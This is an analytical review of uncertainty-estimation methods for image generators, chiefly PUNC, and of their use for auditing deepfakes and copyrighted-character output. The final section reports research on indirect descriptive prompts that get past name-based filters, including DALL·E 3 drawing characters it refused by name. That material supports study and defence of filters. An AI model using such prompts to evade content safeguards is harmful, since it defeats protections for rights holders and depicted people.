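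Now $P$ and $C$ are the sets of token embeddings from a text encoder, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For recall, the program finds the caption token closest to each prompt token and averages the similarities. "Crimson" is close to "red", so matching the two adds most of what an exact match would add to recall.

The two directions correspond only loosely to the two kinds of uncertainty. If someone types "fis" and gets a fist, the typed word is missing from the caption, so recall falls even though the problem is in the prompt. A generator that hasn't learned a subject often draws something else instead, which adds new words to the caption and lowers precision.

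### Rivals that compare pictures

The three rival methods do not use captions. Two of them, DDPM-OOD and LMD, were designed to test whether an existing image is unfamiliar to a diffusion model, so Franchi and colleagues generate an image from each prompt before applying them.

- DDPM-OOD adds different amounts of noise to the image, has the model remove the noise each time, and compares the restored versions with the original.
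- LMD typically hides parts of the image, has the model fill them in, and makes the same comparison.
- 2XDM generates two images from the prompt and compares them with each other.

In each case, uncertainty is higher when the pictures are less alike. Their likeness can be measured by the squared difference between pixels or by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to approximate how similar two pictures look to people.

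With its original settings, DDPM-OOD needs about 50 times as many network runs as generating a single picture. 2XDM doubles the computation needed for generation. PUNC needs only one picture and a run of the captioner, which is itself a large model. DDPM-OOD and LMD also need a generator that works in several steps, so Franchi and colleagues couldn't run them on the one-step generator SDXS.

### The test prompts

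| Set | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20,000 | Detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs by GPT-4, 20 per category |
| Microscopy | 10,000 | Captions of microscope images by LLaVA-Next |
| Remote sensing | 20,000 | Captions of satellite images by LLaVA-Next |
| Textures | 5,000 | Captions of texture photographs by LLaVA-Next |
| Vague | 2,000 | "An image of" or similar, plus the name of an ImageNet category |
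| Adversarial | 1,000 | Ordinary prompts after an automated attack has altered them |
| Corrupted | 20,000 | Ordinary prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes, and a second version that also lacks half the words |

Every test measures how well a score separates one of the other sets from the ordinary prompts. The microscopy, remote sensing and texture sets stand in for epistemic uncertainty, and the last three for aleatoric uncertainty.

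Franchi and colleagues infer that the first three subjects are unfamiliar to the generators because those subjects are scarce in LAION-5B. They did not separately test how badly each generator draws them. Different language models also wrote the ordinary and the unfamiliar prompts, so a score could partly separate the two sets by writing style. Some results below suggest that this happens.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

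With Molmo as the captioner, ROUGE-L recall was the best version of PUNC on average. These are its AUROC figures:

| Generator | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXS | 87.6% | 89.9% | 45.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 90.2% | 83.6% | 47.6% |
| SDXL | 88.2% | 85.7% | 50.7% |
| PixArt-Σ | 97.0% | 97.0% | 84.1% |
| Average | 90.8% | 89.0% | 57.0% |

The results in the first two columns are good. In the third, PUNC does no better than guessing on three of the four generators, and the average is above 50% almost entirely because of PixArt-Σ.

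Franchi and colleagues suggest that the generators may have seen textures in training after all. If so, the texture prompts were mislabeled, and PUNC correctly left them unflagged. But if the generators draw textures badly, PUNC should have flagged the prompts. Finding out which is true would require checking the pictures against the prompts by another method.

PixArt-Σ does best on all three sets. One possible reason, unrelated to what the model has learned, is that it accepts prompts of up to 300 tokens, while the other three stop at 77. If the end of a long prompt is cut off before it reaches the generator, nothing in the image can match the missing text. If the score still uses the full prompt, recall falls as much for familiar prompts as for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

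The rivals did worse on the first two sets and sometimes better on the third:

| Method | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUNC, ROUGE-L recall | 90.8% | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| PUNC, BERTScore recall | 89.3% | 73.6% | 57.0% |
| DDPM-OOD, pixels | 66.3% | 73.1% | 72.6% |
| DDPM-OOD, LPIPS | 21.7% | 82.6% | 37.7% |
| LMD, pixels | 56.2% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| LMD, LPIPS | 22.8% | 85.4% | 41.9% |
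| 2XDM, pixels | 46.6% | 38.6% | 52.4% |
| 2XDM, LPIPS | 23.9% | 40.6% | 32.1% |

(The DDPM-OOD and LMD averages leave out SDXS. Leaving it out for PUNC as well gives ROUGE-L recall 91.8%, 88.8% and 60.8%, so the ranking doesn't change.)

The figures near 20% are more damaging to the image-comparison approach than figures near 50% would be, because they mean that microscope prompts usually look less uncertain than ordinary ones. A plausible reason is that microscope pictures resemble each other, with similar blobs on a plain background, so two of them can look alike even if neither matches its prompt. An operator could reverse the direction of the score for microscopy, but DDPM-OOD with LPIPS would then fail on remote sensing, where it currently gets 82.6%, so the score isn't much use unless the operator already knows the subject.

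Generating more pictures doesn't solve this. In the CVPR supplement, Franchi and colleagues generated seven pictures per prompt instead of two, apparently with PixArt-Σ, and the LPIPS version's score on microscopy fell from 24.3% to 11.6%. Comparing two pictures by their CLIP embeddings worked better, at 62.8%, because the embeddings capture more of what a picture depicts. This supports PUNC's basic idea of comparing meanings rather than appearances.

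### Results on vague and garbled prompts

For the other three sets, Franchi and colleagues use precision. The average AUROC figures, again with Molmo, are:

| Method | Vague | Adversarial | Misspelled | Misspelled, half the words missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUNC, ROUGE-L precision | 100.0% | 66.8% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| PUNC, BERTScore precision | 59.0% | 66.2% | 74.0% | 74.1% |
| Best rival | 58.7% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

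The perfect score is suspicious, and differences in prompt length are a simple explanation for it. The longest common sequence can't be longer than the prompt, so precision can't exceed the prompt's length divided by the caption's length. Molmo writes long captions, and one printed in full in the supplement has about 85 words. With a caption that long, the prompt "An image of goldfish" can't get a precision above 4/85, or about 5%, even if the generator draws a flawless goldfish. A 46-word prompt could reach 54%.

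The test compares very short prompts with long ones, using a score that automatically penalises short prompts. A rule that flags every prompt under ten words would probably do about as well without generating any images.

It's also debatable whether these prompts are vague in the sense that matters. "An image of goldfish" specifies the subject and leaves the background open, whereas "fis" could lead the generator to draw the wrong thing altogether.

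Another result in the supplement points to the same problem with length. To check that recall suits unfamiliar prompts and precision suits vague ones, Franchi and colleagues divided the AUROC of BERTScore recall by that of BERTScore precision:

| Set | Recall's AUROC divided by precision's |
|---|---|
| Microscopy | 2.25 |
| Remote sensing | 1.65 |
| Textures | 1.12 |
| Vague | 0.06 |
| Adversarial | 0.30 |
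| Misspelled | 0.45 |
| Misspelled, half the words missing | 0.44 |

The ratios are above 1 for unfamiliar prompts and below 1 for the rest, as hoped, but the 0.06 is too extreme. Precision's AUROC can't exceed 100%, so recall's must be about 6% at most, which means that vague prompts nearly always have higher recall than ordinary ones. The vague and ordinary prompts cover the same ImageNet categories, so a score that measured only the generator's knowledge should be near 50%. Recall probably differs so much because a caption can easily cover a prompt of four or five words but is more likely to miss something in a long description.

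This matters when PUNC is used on real traffic, where prompts vary greatly in length. A high precision-based score may just mean that the prompt was short, and a high recall-based score may mean that it was long. One fix would be to compare each prompt only with others of similar length.

The adversarial result of 67% is modest, and it provides little evidence about harmful requests because the attack altered prompts that were originally harmless descriptions of ImageNet photographs.

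ROUGE got an AUROC of 34% on the misspelled prompts, which means that the clean prompts tended to look more uncertain than the misspelled ones. This is the strangest result, because exact word matching should penalize spelling mistakes and so give a high AUROC. The figure is close to 27% on the three generators with the 77-token limit and 54% on PixArt-Σ, so truncation may contribute to the low score.

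BERTScore's 74% makes more sense, since a misspelled word can still have an embedding close to the original. Franchi and colleagues recommend BERTScore for such prompts for this reason. But the number is doubtful, because the supplement's BERTScore precision results for Molmo and a second captioner, Llama 3.2 Vision, are identical to the second decimal place on every generator and every set of prompts. The two captioners' ROUGE results differ, so at least one set of BERTScore results is almost certainly a copying error. With LLaVA-Next as the captioner, BERTScore precision scores only 40% on the misspelled prompts.

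Removing half the words should also have changed Molmo's scores noticeably, but the averages moved by less than 0.1 percentage points. Franchi and colleagues have released their code, so someone could rerun these tests. Until someone does, it's best not to rely on any of the results for misspelled prompts.

### Two columns that are easy to misread

The paper also reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision here means the share of flagged cases that are real targets, as is usual in detection. PUNC seems to far outperform its rivals on this measure. For vague prompts, BERTScore precision averages 92%, while most rivals score below 10%.

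Most of that gap comes from which group of prompts each AUPR figure treats as the target. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR equal to the target group's share of the test set. With 2,000 vague prompts and 20,000 ordinary ones, that is 9% if the vague prompts are the target and 91% if the ordinary ones are. The other methods' figures fit the first definition, and PUNC's fit the second.

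On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PUNC with BERTScore has an AUROC of 37%, which is worse than guessing, and an AUPR of 87%. 2XDM with pixels has an AUROC of 51% and an AUPR of 10%. AUROC is the fairer basis for comparison because it doesn't change when the groups swap roles and the score reverses direction.

FPR95 does change, and it seems to have the same problem. For ROUGE-L recall with Molmo, the paper reports an average FPR95 of 41% on microscopy, 49% on remote sensing and 89% on textures. Under the definition that applies to a filter, 41% would mean that a threshold that catches 95% of microscopy prompts also wrongly flags 41% of ordinary ones. But if PUNC's results treat ordinary prompts as the targets, 41% means that a threshold that lets through 95% of ordinary prompts also lets through 41% of microscopy prompts.

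The decimals support this second reading. On the vague set, every FPR95 figure for PUNC on an individual generator is a multiple of 0.05%, such as 82.85% or 78.00%. One error among 2,000 vague prompts changes the rate by 0.05 percentage points. One error among 20,000 ordinary prompts would change it by only 0.005 points, and the other methods' figures, such as 96.56%, are consistent with that smaller step.

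If this is right, PUNC catches about 59% of microscope prompts, 51% of remote-sensing prompts and 11% of texture prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones. The first two results are respectable, but a 5% error rate on ordinary prompts still means many false alarms for a busy service, where unusual requests may be far rarer than in a test set.

### What the captioner knows

PUNC's score depends on two models, and only one of them is the generator under test. When Franchi and colleagues replaced the captioner and kept everything else the same, the average AUROC of ROUGE-L recall changed a great deal:

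| Captioner | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 90.8% | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| LLaVA-Next | 69.0% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 47.0% | 53.8% | 52.5% |

With Llama, a detector that had looked excellent on microscopy does no better than guessing. BERTScore recall is less fragile, but it still falls from 89.3% with Molmo to 62.9% with Llama. (On textures Llama does better than Molmo by that measure, at 68.7% against 57.0%.)

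The sample captions in the supplement suggest that Llama isn't simply bad at describing pictures. For one microscopy prompt about a tissue sample, Llama described SDXL's picture as a detailed view of muscle tissue, with fibres and membranes. Molmo described the same picture as a collection of red, oval-shaped objects with white patterns inside them, and only later mentioned that they might be cells or tissue.

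If Llama's caption is right, SDXL followed the prompt reasonably well and the uncertainty should be low. Molmo's caption shares fewer of the important words with the prompt, which raises the uncertainty. This improves Molmo's result on the benchmark, which counts every microscopy prompt as unfamiliar to the generator. Some of Molmo's 90.8% may therefore reflect its difficulty in captioning microscope pictures. One example can't show how common this is, but for any subject, a low match can mean either that the generator couldn't draw it or that the captioner couldn't recognize it.

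LLaVA-Next's caption for the same picture opens with a 23-word sentence that appears word for word in the prompt. LLaVA-Next also wrote the microscopy prompts, so it probably tends to describe such pictures in the same way. This raises recall on the unfamiliar prompts and makes them look familiar. Molmo words its captions differently, which may lower recall on those prompts only because of style.

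The supplement proposes averaging the BERTScore results of three captioners: Molmo, LLaVA-Next and Qwen. The combination did better than Molmo alone:

| | Microscopy | Remote sensing | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Molmo alone | 97.8% | 91.9% | 84.4% |
| AUROC, three captioners | 98.3% | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| FPR95, Molmo alone | 10.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| FPR95, three captioners | 7.6% | 33.7% | 53.7% |

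The gain on textures is substantial. However, the figures for Molmo alone exactly match those for PixArt-Σ, so the test seems to cover only the generator on which PUNC already worked best. The combination doesn't include Llama, and the operator has to run three captioners for every picture. Averaging also won't help with a subject that none of the captioners recognises.

This is a serious but perhaps temporary limitation of the proposed safeguard. Molmo and the other captioners in this test have between 7 and 11 billion parameters, and a stronger captioner would recognise more subjects. Even so, an auditor should test the captioner on real pictures of each subject before attributing a low score to the generator.

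### Estimates from inside the generator

PUNC needs no access to the generator's internals. Bayesian methods do, because they use the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training produces one set of weights, but many slightly different sets would fit the training images about as well. Bayesian methods measure how much the output varies across these sets. If it varies a lot, the training data left the output largely undetermined, which is close to the textbook meaning of epistemic uncertainty.

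Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, apply this to finished generators without retraining them:

1. They generate a picture from some starting noise.
2. They draw five alternative versions of the network's last layer from an approximate distribution of plausible weights (the Laplace approximation).
3. They generate a picture with each version from the same starting noise.
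4. They turn all six pictures into CLIP embeddings and measure how spread out these are.

One test of the score started with 12,000 generated pictures of ImageNet categories and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. The quality of the remaining set was measured by FID, a standard score for how much a set of generated pictures differs from real ones, where lower is better. With one of the generators tested, 10,000 pictures chosen at random had an FID of 9.46. Selecting them with BayesDiff, an earlier Bayesian method, lowered the FID to 9.16, and selecting them with the new uncertainty score lowered it to 7.89.

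The most uncertain images were full of visual errors, and it was often hard to tell what they showed. The least uncertain looked like textbook examples of their category. The score is therefore useful for quality control but awkward as a filter for copied characters, because a textbook example of a famous character is what its owner would object to.

Jazbec and colleagues compute the score for each starting noise, not for the prompt alone, so the same prompt can get a low score with one seed and a high score with another. An operator could average over several seeds, but each one adds computation. The default version runs the network 250 times in addition to the 50 needed for the picture. A reduced version with one alternative network and half the steps needs only 25 extra runs and retains most of the benefit.

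Computing the score from pixels instead of CLIP embeddings made it overly sensitive to the background.

Gupta and colleagues argue that uncertainty can arise anywhere in the network, so a method that varies only the last layer will miss uncertainty from earlier layers. Their method, FLARE, uses a random sample of weights from the whole network. They prove that, under certain conditions on the network, FLARE's error shrinks as the sample grows.

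In their experiments, the generator produces artificial time series and the score decides which to keep. They then train a classifier to tell the remaining series from real ones. If filtering removes the classifier's entire advantage over guessing, the method gets 100%. On a dataset of sine waves, FLARE got 93%, a last-layer version got 47% and BayesDiff got 13%. On damped sine waves, the last-layer version got −19%, so its filtering made things worse. (FLARE's result there is 76% according to the text and 85% according to the table.)

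That is decent evidence against relying on the last layer for small problems of this kind. It is weaker evidence about image generators, where the last-layer method of Jazbec and colleagues worked well and nobody has yet tried FLARE. None of these experiments tested whether the scores could detect unfamiliar or forbidden prompts.

*EMoE* scores a prompt's uncertainty by comparing the expert components of a single generator. It separated English from Finnish prompts with an AUROC of 73.9%, compared with 57.1% for an earlier measure of disagreement between diffusion networks. When the researchers sorted 40,000 English prompts into quarters by uncertainty, the average match between picture and prompt fell only from 31.6 in the most certain quarter to 31.2 in the least certain. Switching from English to Finnish nearly halved it, from 31.4 to 16.4. The score seems to detect large gaps in a model's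 knowledge more reliably than small ones.

The uncertainty score can also respond to a single familiar word. Nearly half of the Finnish prompts containing "pizza", a word both languages share, were in the most certain quarter. The pictures often did contain pizza, so the score wasn't wrong. But a prompt can combine familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and a single score for the whole prompt can hide the difference.

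### Measuring vagueness from the text alone

*How Confident are Video Models?* introduces S-QUBED, a method for video generators that estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in separate stages. The aleatoric stage does not require generating any videos.

In the first stage, a language model rewrites the prompt in ten more specific ways. Rewrites of "a cat napping" will all involve a sleeping cat, while rewrites of "a cat doing something" might involve jumping, eating or meowing. The program turns the ten versions into embeddings and uses their spread as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. This stage involves only text, so it could serve as a check on the prompt alone, and it doesn't obviously penalise a short prompt whose subject is clear.

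In the second stage, the generator makes ten videos for each of the ten versions, and the spread within each version measures the epistemic uncertainty. This takes 100 videos per prompt, too many for live requests.

The evidence is fairly thin so far. On one video dataset, more uncertain prompts gave less accurate results, and the link was clearly significant for the two kinds of uncertainty combined. For aleatoric uncertainty alone, the link fell just short of the usual 95% confidence level on both datasets tested.

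An example in the same paper shows a problem for any score based on agreement. When prompted for a video of Jeff Einstein walking on a beach, the generator produced one of Albert Einstein. If it does this every time, the videos will agree with each other and the measured epistemic uncertainty will be low, even though the model has no information about what Jeff Einstein looks like.

### Prompts that the benchmark left out

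The PUNC benchmark can show whether a score picks out unfamiliar, short or garbled prompts. It has no set of forbidden requests or matching set of allowed ones, so its figures don't measure how well PUNC would work as a filter.

The way PUNC works suggests it may also have trouble with real people. Suppose someone asks for "a photo of Jane Doe at a cafe", where Jane Doe is a private person, and the captioner describes the result as "a photo of a woman at a cafe". Six of the eight words in the prompt match, so ROUGE-L recall is 75%. The captioner wasn't trained on pictures of Jane Doe, so it would write the same caption for a perfect likeness as for a stranger. PUNC would then give both pictures the same score, although only the first is a deepfake.

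Famous people and characters are easier, because the captioner may recognise them. But it might still write "a cartoon mouse" where the prompt has "Mickey Mouse", which would lower recall even if the picture copied him exactly. In their tests with politicians and characters, Franchi and colleagues asked Molmo whether the person or character was in the picture instead of comparing captions with prompts.

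## Experiments with named politicians and characters

Franchi and colleagues ran two small tests that come closer to deepfakes and copied characters than their main benchmark does. One uses politicians and the other uses fictional characters. Both follow the same steps:

1. The researchers wrote prompts containing the name of a person or character.
2. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SDXS and PixArt-Σ each drew pictures from the prompts.
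3. For each picture, Molmo answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the named subject was in it.

The score for a name is the percentage of pictures that got a yes. Franchi and colleagues read a high score as low uncertainty, meaning that the generator has learned what the subject looks like and can make a deepfake or a copy. They report the percentages as "accuracy" and give no formula for turning them into an uncertainty score. The obvious formula is to subtract them from 100%.

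### Results for politicians

The test covers one leader from each G7 country, with King Charles III standing in for Britain. These are the percentages of pictures in which Molmo recognised the person:

| | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXS | PixArt-Σ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmanuel Macron | 98 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 95 |
| Joe Biden | 96 | 80 | 76 | 90 | 85.5 |
| Olaf Scholz | 88 | 88 | 82 | 78 | 84 |
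| Justin Trudeau | 94 | 78 | 80 | 36 | 72 |
| Fumio Kishida | 88 | 62 | 70 | 62 | 70.5 |
| King Charles III | 94 | 60 | 40 | 76 | 67.5 |
| Giorgia Meloni | 21 | 18 | 28 | 15 | 20.5 |
| All seven | 82.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 70.7 |

On this reading, all four generators can draw Macron and none can reliably draw Meloni. For some of the others, results vary widely between generators. Trudeau gets 94% with SDXL but 36% with PixArt-Σ, so an audit of one generator is weak evidence about another.

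The bottom row differs from the one in the preprint and the published supplement, which both give averages of 95.5% for SDXL, 78% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 72.5% for SDXS and 74% for PixArt-Σ. Those figures match the averages for only four of the seven people: Trudeau, Charles, Macron and Biden. The overall average of 70.71% does cover all seven. Most likely, the researchers added Kishida, Scholz and Meloni later and forgot to update the last column. The mistake overstates every generator's average and puts PixArt-Σ third when it should be last.

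The number of pictures per score is also unclear. Franchi and colleagues mention 100 prompts, but every score for the characters and for the six people other than Meloni is an even number. With 100 pictures per score, about half should be odd. Fifty pictures per score would explain the pattern, and SDXL's lead over the others on Macron, 98% against 94%, would then be two pictures. Meloni's scores of 21% and 15% don't fit the pattern, so her pictures may come from a separate run.

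Meloni may do so badly because older training data probably contains fewer pictures of her than of Biden or Macron. She became prime minister in October 2022, after the release of LAION-5B. Counting her training images would show whether she is above or below the imitation threshold that Verma and colleagues found for politicians, but Franchi and colleagues did not count training images for anyone in the test.

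### Results for characters

| | Darth Vader | Pikachu | Mickey Mouse | Donald Duck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 96 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 97.5 |
| SDXL | 98 | 100 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| SDXS | 100 | 96 | 96 | 90 | 95.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 96 | 88 | 86 | 80 | 87.5 |
| Average | 97.5 | 96 | 94 | 90 | 94.4 |

Both versions of the paper print "8" for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Donald Duck. That must be a typo for 80, because with 8 the generator's average would be 69.5% instead of the printed 87.5%, and the average for Donald Duck would be 72% instead of 90%.

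The characters score higher than the politicians on every generator, and PixArt-Σ goes from last place on politicians to first on characters. Franchi and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data, which is plausible, but they don't test it. Some of the gap may also come from the recogniser, since Darth Vader's helmet is much easier to identify than a particular middle-aged man in a suit.

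The paper reports no check of Molmo on real pictures of the characters or on pictures of similar characters, so nobody knows how often it would answer yes to a generic cartoon mouse when the question mentions Mickey. The main conclusion, that these generators can draw all four characters, is probably still right because the scores are high and the characters are famous. But a yes from Molmo shows only that it recognised the character. A court would use other standards to decide whether the picture is close enough to infringe.

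### How the recogniser's errors blur the results

For the politicians, Franchi and colleagues checked Molmo on real photographs from the web. They measured recall, the share of photographs of a person that got a yes, and precision, the share of yes answers that were correct. Recall for Kishida was only 33%. For Scholz, recall was 100% but precision was 55%, so nearly half of the yes answers were for photographs of someone else.

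A standard correction shows how much this matters. If a share $q$ of the generated pictures really shows the person, the share that gets a yes should be

$$y = r\,q + f\,(1 - q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{y - f}{r - f}$$

Here

- $y$ is the share of generated pictures that got a yes,
- $r$ is the recall, and
- $f$ is the rate of false yes answers on pictures of other people.

The supplement does not give $f$, but precision and recall limit what it can be. For every 55 correct yes answers about Scholz there were 45 false ones. If the test used as many photographs of other people as of him, $f$ is 45/55, or 82%. If it used twice as many, $f$ is 41%. Applying both assumptions to everyone's average score gives:

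| | Recall | Precision | Pictures that got a yes | Corrected, equal numbers | Corrected, twice as many others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Charles III | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 68% | 68% |
| Justin Trudeau | 100% | 88% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Joe Biden | 100% | 83% | 85.5% | 82% | 84% |
| Emmanuel Macron | 100% | 82% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Olaf Scholz | 100% | 55% | 84% | 12% | 73% |
| Giorgia Meloni | 73% | 61% | 20.5% | below 0% | below 0% |
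| Fumio Kishida | 33% | 83% | 70.5% | above 100% | above 100% |

The first four scores hardly change. Scholz's 84% is almost uninformative, because it is consistent both with a generator that can rarely draw him and with one that usually can.

The last two rows are impossible, so at least one assumption behind the correction is wrong. Meloni's figure becomes possible if photographs of other people outnumbered hers by somewhat more than two to one. Even then, her low score is informative, because Molmo should have answered yes about 73% of the time if the generators had drawn her perfectly every time, far above the 15% to 28% in the test.

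No such adjustment works for Kishida. Even if every generated picture were a perfect likeness of him, a recogniser with 33% recall should label only about a third of them as Kishida. Molmo labelled between 62% and 88% of them as Kishida.

Small samples explain some of this. Franchi and colleagues say they used 20 images of the politicians, but 20 per person can't produce recalls of 33% and 73%, whereas 5 and 11 out of 15 would fit. With 15 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for Kishida's recall would run from about 12% to 62%, still well below SDXL's 88%.

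A better explanation is that Molmo behaves differently on generated pictures. A generator that has never learned Kishida's face can still use his name to draw a Japanese man, perhaps with a suit and a flag. Molmo may well answer yes when asked whether such a picture shows Fumio Kishida. The check's photographs of other people showed non-politicians, so they would reveal this problem only if some happened to look like the generator's guess. A proper control would ask Molmo the same question about pictures generated from a prompt such as "a Japanese politician in a suit".

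The preprint's own example of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its later test. Franchi and colleagues use a PixArt-Σ picture of Kishida to illustrate an unfamiliar subject, yet PixArt-Σ scores 62% on him in the test, well above its 36% for Trudeau. Either most of the yes answers behind that 62% are false, or Kishida is a poor example of an unknown subject. Someone who can recognise Kishida could settle the matter by looking at the 50 or so pictures. The supplement mentions a visual inspection, which favoured SDXL, but reports no counts.

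### Would a better recogniser help?

Peinl and Tischler (2025, *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*) showed the same version of Molmo other photographs and asked it to name the person. With English prompts, it correctly named 61.6% of international celebrities but only 2.6% of German ones, a group that includes the footballer Toni Kroos and the politician Markus Söder. Naming someone is harder than confirming a name given in the question, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Molmo's recall for Scholz, but they make it more plausible that Molmo answered yes about him without recognizing his face.

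The best model in that study, Qwen 2.5 VL, did much better on the international celebrities, naming 92.9% of them, but still named only 17.2% of the German ones. Some of the German celebrities are so obscure that Peinl and Tischler doubt every German would know them. Better recognisers therefore help most with people who are famous worldwide.

Newer models are not always better at identifying celebrities in photographs. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes a pilot test of InternVL3.5 on four photographs of each of six celebrities. The 14-billion-parameter version correctly identified Barack Obama and Donald Trump in every photograph of them, but got only one of the other 16 photographs right. It twice identified Lionel Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo.

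A face-embedding model is more suitable for faces. Verma and colleagues used one to compare each face with reference photographs. On their reference photographs of celebrities, the average similarity was at least 0.56 for faces of the same person and at most 0.36 for faces of different people, so a threshold of 0.46 separated the two groups without error. On generated pictures, the similarity scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85.

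This method needs photographs of the person, but the embedding model doesn't need to have learned that person's name, so in principle it works for private people too. One risk is that the face model may have trouble telling people apart in some demographic groups. This problem distorted the scores from an earlier model that Verma and colleagues tried, until they replaced it.

### From an audit to a filter

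The tests work reasonably well as an audit because they show which people and characters on a list of sensitive names a generator can draw. Open generators suit these tests because testers can't see what a commercial service's model can draw if the service refuses prompts with celebrity names.

Testing a filter would also require allowed prompts, but all eleven names in these experiments are of politicians or protected characters. Without a second group for comparison, AUROC can't be computed. A rule that flags every name a generator draws recognisably at least half the time would flag 38 of the 44 combinations of name and generator. Since a rule that flags everything would flag all 44, this result doesn't show that the rule can distinguish names that should be blocked from those that should be allowed.

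The nearest thing to a set of allowed prompts is in a third experiment in the same supplement, which Franchi and colleagues designed to study bias. They asked the generators for people in 13 jobs, such as nurse or firefighter, and specified each person's race and gender. They then used the same kind of yes/no question to check whether the picture matched. These are harmless requests, and averaging the results over the jobs gives a rough comparison:

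| | Politicians | Characters | Workers, race correct | Workers, gender correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 83% | 97% | 82% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69% | 88% | 56% | 64% |
| SDXS | 67% | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| PixArt-Σ | 64% | 98% | 95% | 100% |

PixArt-Σ's uncertainty appears about the same for a female firefighter as for Mickey Mouse, and higher for the politicians. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, uncertainty looks higher for the harmless requests than for the politicians, so even the direction of the difference depends on the generator. The comparison is crude because drawing someone of the right gender is much easier than drawing a particular person. The scores for each job also come in steps of one sixth, which suggests very few pictures. Still, the results don't suggest a threshold that would stop the restricted requests and let the harmless ones through.

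Franchi and colleagues also did not set a threshold or block any prompts. If an operator wanted to block pictures of Mickey Mouse, Molmo's answer for each picture would be more useful than the percentage, which measures the generator's average success with a name and takes dozens of pictures to estimate.

The experiments include no private people, although they are the usual targets of non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Adding them to this design would not help much, because Molmo could not distinguish a private person's likeness from a stranger's, as in the Jane Doe example.

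Every prompt in the tests of politicians and characters contains the subject's name, which the researchers use to choose the question they ask Molmo. But a user can try to generate an image of Mickey Mouse without naming him. The operator would then have to ask about every character on its list, or ask an open question and rely on the recogniser to name the right one.

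## Experiments with prompts that describe a character without naming it

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produces Nintendo's Mario. Such indirect prompts, which describe a character or person without naming them, get past any filter that only searches for names. People can also write them by accident. *AMCR* (2025), a framework for assessing copyright risk, gives a similar example (a plumber with a red hat) and notes that earlier methods largely overlook such general prompts.

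### How often a description is enough

He and colleagues tested 50 well-known characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They used five image generators (Playground v2.5, SDXL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 3) and one video generator, VideoFusion. They scored the results in two ways:

- The detection count is the number of the 50 characters that GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, recognises in the pictures. Lower is safer.
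- The consistency score measures whether a picture still shows the general kind of thing the user wanted. For Mickey Mouse that is a "cartoon mouse", and a second model estimates the probability that the picture shows one. An average of about 0.75 is high and 0.33 is low.

The second score is there because a generator that returned a random picture for every prompt would do very well on the first.

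GPT-4V is a decent judge but makes mistakes. When asked whether a picture contained any copyrighted character, it agreed with the majority of six human annotators, all of whom co-wrote the paper, on 82.5% of a sample of 200 pictures. When the question named the character, agreement fell to 69%. This is a bad sign for the tests in which Franchi and colleagues asked Molmo about one name at a time, although Molmo may behave differently.

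Most of the experiments used Playground v2.5. Its detection counts were:

| Prompt | Characters detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 |
| 50 keywords | 29.7 |
| 20 keywords | 28.0 |
| 60-word description | 24 (21 in another experiment) |
| 5 keywords common in LAION captions | 19.7 |
| 10 keywords | 14.0 |
| Name with one letter changed | 8 |
| Name with three letters changed | 1 |

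Names produced about 60% of the characters and descriptions about 48%. The 48% seems to be a favourable case, because it matches the result for the description, out of 100 per character, whose embedding was closest to that of the name. The descriptions with the most distant embeddings produced only 16 characters.

The five LAION keywords did nearly as well as a full description. To find them, He and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest 50 keywords per character, then kept the five that appear most often with the character's name in the captions of LAION, a large training dataset. A model trained on those captions presumably learns to associate the words with the character, even if they look generic to a person.

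Other researchers got lower rates with the same 50 characters. Chiba-Okabe and Su used 50-word descriptions and detected about 27% of the characters on each of three generators (*Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, 2024). Sarna, Li and von Gablenz used ten keywords per character, and human judges recognised 12% of the characters on Stable Diffusion 2, 32% on PixArt and 38% on Stable Diffusion 3 (*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, 2025). The rate depends on the wording, the generator and the judge.

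Commercial filters don't solve the problem. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named the characters, but He and colleagues show that it drew several of them from 60-word descriptions. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) found that more recent systems still have this weakness.

Misspelled names mostly failed to produce the character, so there is little need for an uncertainty score to catch them. The test covered only one model and replaced letters at random, so a persistent user might still find a spelling that works. If a service first passes prompts to a language model, that model might even correct the spelling. The DALL·E instructions that He and colleagues obtained tell the language model to watch for misspelled names of real people, such as "Barake Obema". But the most effective indirect prompts consist of ordinary,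 correctly spelled words.

### Why two measures of uncertainty disagree

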